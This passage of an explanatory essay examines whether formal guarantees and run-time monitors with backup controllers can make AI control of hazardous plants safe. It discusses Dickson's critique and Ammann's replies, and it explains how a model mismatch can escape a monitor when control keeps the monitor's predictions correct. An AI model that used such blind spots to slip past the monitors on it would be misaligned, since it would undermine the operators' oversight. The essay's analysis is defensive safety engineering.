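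Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that combining tests, structural models and evidence of good engineering practice raises the reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough for the most demanding systems. The difficulty persists in current practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at safety integrity level 4, but another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

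### Whether a plant can be modelled well enough

Because testing is so slow, strong claims about rare failures have to rest partly on models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that models of the physical world are not good enough to support strong guarantees and will not be soon. He is responding mainly to the guaranteed safe AI proposals of Dalrymple and colleagues and to a related paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro.

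Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

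He also doubts that anyone could model the most serious AI threats or collect the initial data for such a model. He argues that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating years of activity in a human body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. Finally, a person who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them, so proofs about physical systems would need continual inspections.

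The objections about complexity and data are much weaker for a single plant. Engineers can use a heat balance to bound a reactor's temperature without tracking each molecule, and instruments already measure many of the starting conditions. The objection about inspection is just as strong for a plant. At Buncefield, the control-room screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors didn't know. A proof that assumed the button worked would not have applied to the actual depot. Ammann's revised thesis for ARIA treats this as an open problem, because people who did not produce a proof need good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question.

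### Conservative models

Ammann answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee concerns a model, but argues that the model need not be exact. For example, it could predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Such a model is sound if all its predictions are true, even if they leave a great deal open. It also needs only a range for the starting conditions.

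Dickson says the proposals' supporters believe in failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that a proof can instead establish an upper bound on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a subsystem overheats. Agustin Martinez Suñe makes the same point in reply to Dickson. They are right, and an upper bound is what the owner of a hazardous plant normally needs.

Conservative models work when engineers know how far the plant can differ from the model. For the reactor with the dirty jacket and the reactive feed, allowing a range of 20% for each lowered the highest recoverable temperature by about 1.5 °C, and the plant could still run. But if the model also had to allow for an unknown heat source that added 0.3 °C a minute, that source could cancel all the cooling, leaving the reactor no safe range above its balance point. Assuming very little about rare events can be equally useless. For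 example, the formula used by Esmaeili and colleagues required an impossible margin of 632 °C.

Engineers therefore have to choose ranges that are wide enough for the assumptions to hold but narrow enough to allow production, and they can't use a proof to check whether they chose correctly.

Ammann also argues that a simplified model can be good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. This is weak evidence for safety, because a missed ball harms nobody and the approximation has no certified limit on its error, as Ammann notes. In the 2026 study of the Darmstadt heating network, which is more like an industrial plant, the AI's simulated savings disappeared in the real factory.

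### Checking the model while the plant runs

Ammann's other main defence is a run-time monitor with a backup controller. Even a guarantee needs the monitor, because it holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is.

She adds that the proof may need to cover only a short period. In black-box simplex, a version of Simplex, each check that the backup could still recover the plant covers only about the next two time steps. Short-term guarantees can be enough for a plant with a working backup, because each check renews the guarantee before it expires, though Dickson regards them as a limitation.

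Run-time checks work best when faults develop slowly and measurements are independent. Suppose the tank's gauge is accurate to within 5 cm and the tank's closed inlet leaks enough to raise the level by 0.1 m/h. After an hour, the reading will have risen by more than the gauge's error is likely to explain. From 9 m, the tank would take ten hours to overflow, so the operators have time to find the leak. Bo and colleagues' simulated reactor, by contrast, can pass its limit within seconds, which leaves very little time to detect a mismatch and act on it.

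The cautious backup controller may also depend on the equipment that has failed. Fouling in a cooling jacket, for example, reduces the cooling available to the AI and its backup equally. An early sign might be that the cooling valve has to open further than before to hold the same temperature, so a monitor should compare both valve positions and temperatures with earlier readings.

Good control can make a fault harder for the monitor to detect. In the earlier example, two rooms behave identically under the rule u = −0.8x. The model uses a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, but insulation work and a failing heater have changed the real values to 0.7 and 0.25. With either set of values, the temperature's deviation from its target halves at each step, so the monitor's predictions remain correct. But the heater now has only half the effect that the backup controller was designed for. An exact match like this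 is unlikely, but a partial one can delay detection. Engineers can detect the change by making small, planned adjustments to the heating, or by deliberately running the backup controller while the temperature is far from any limit.
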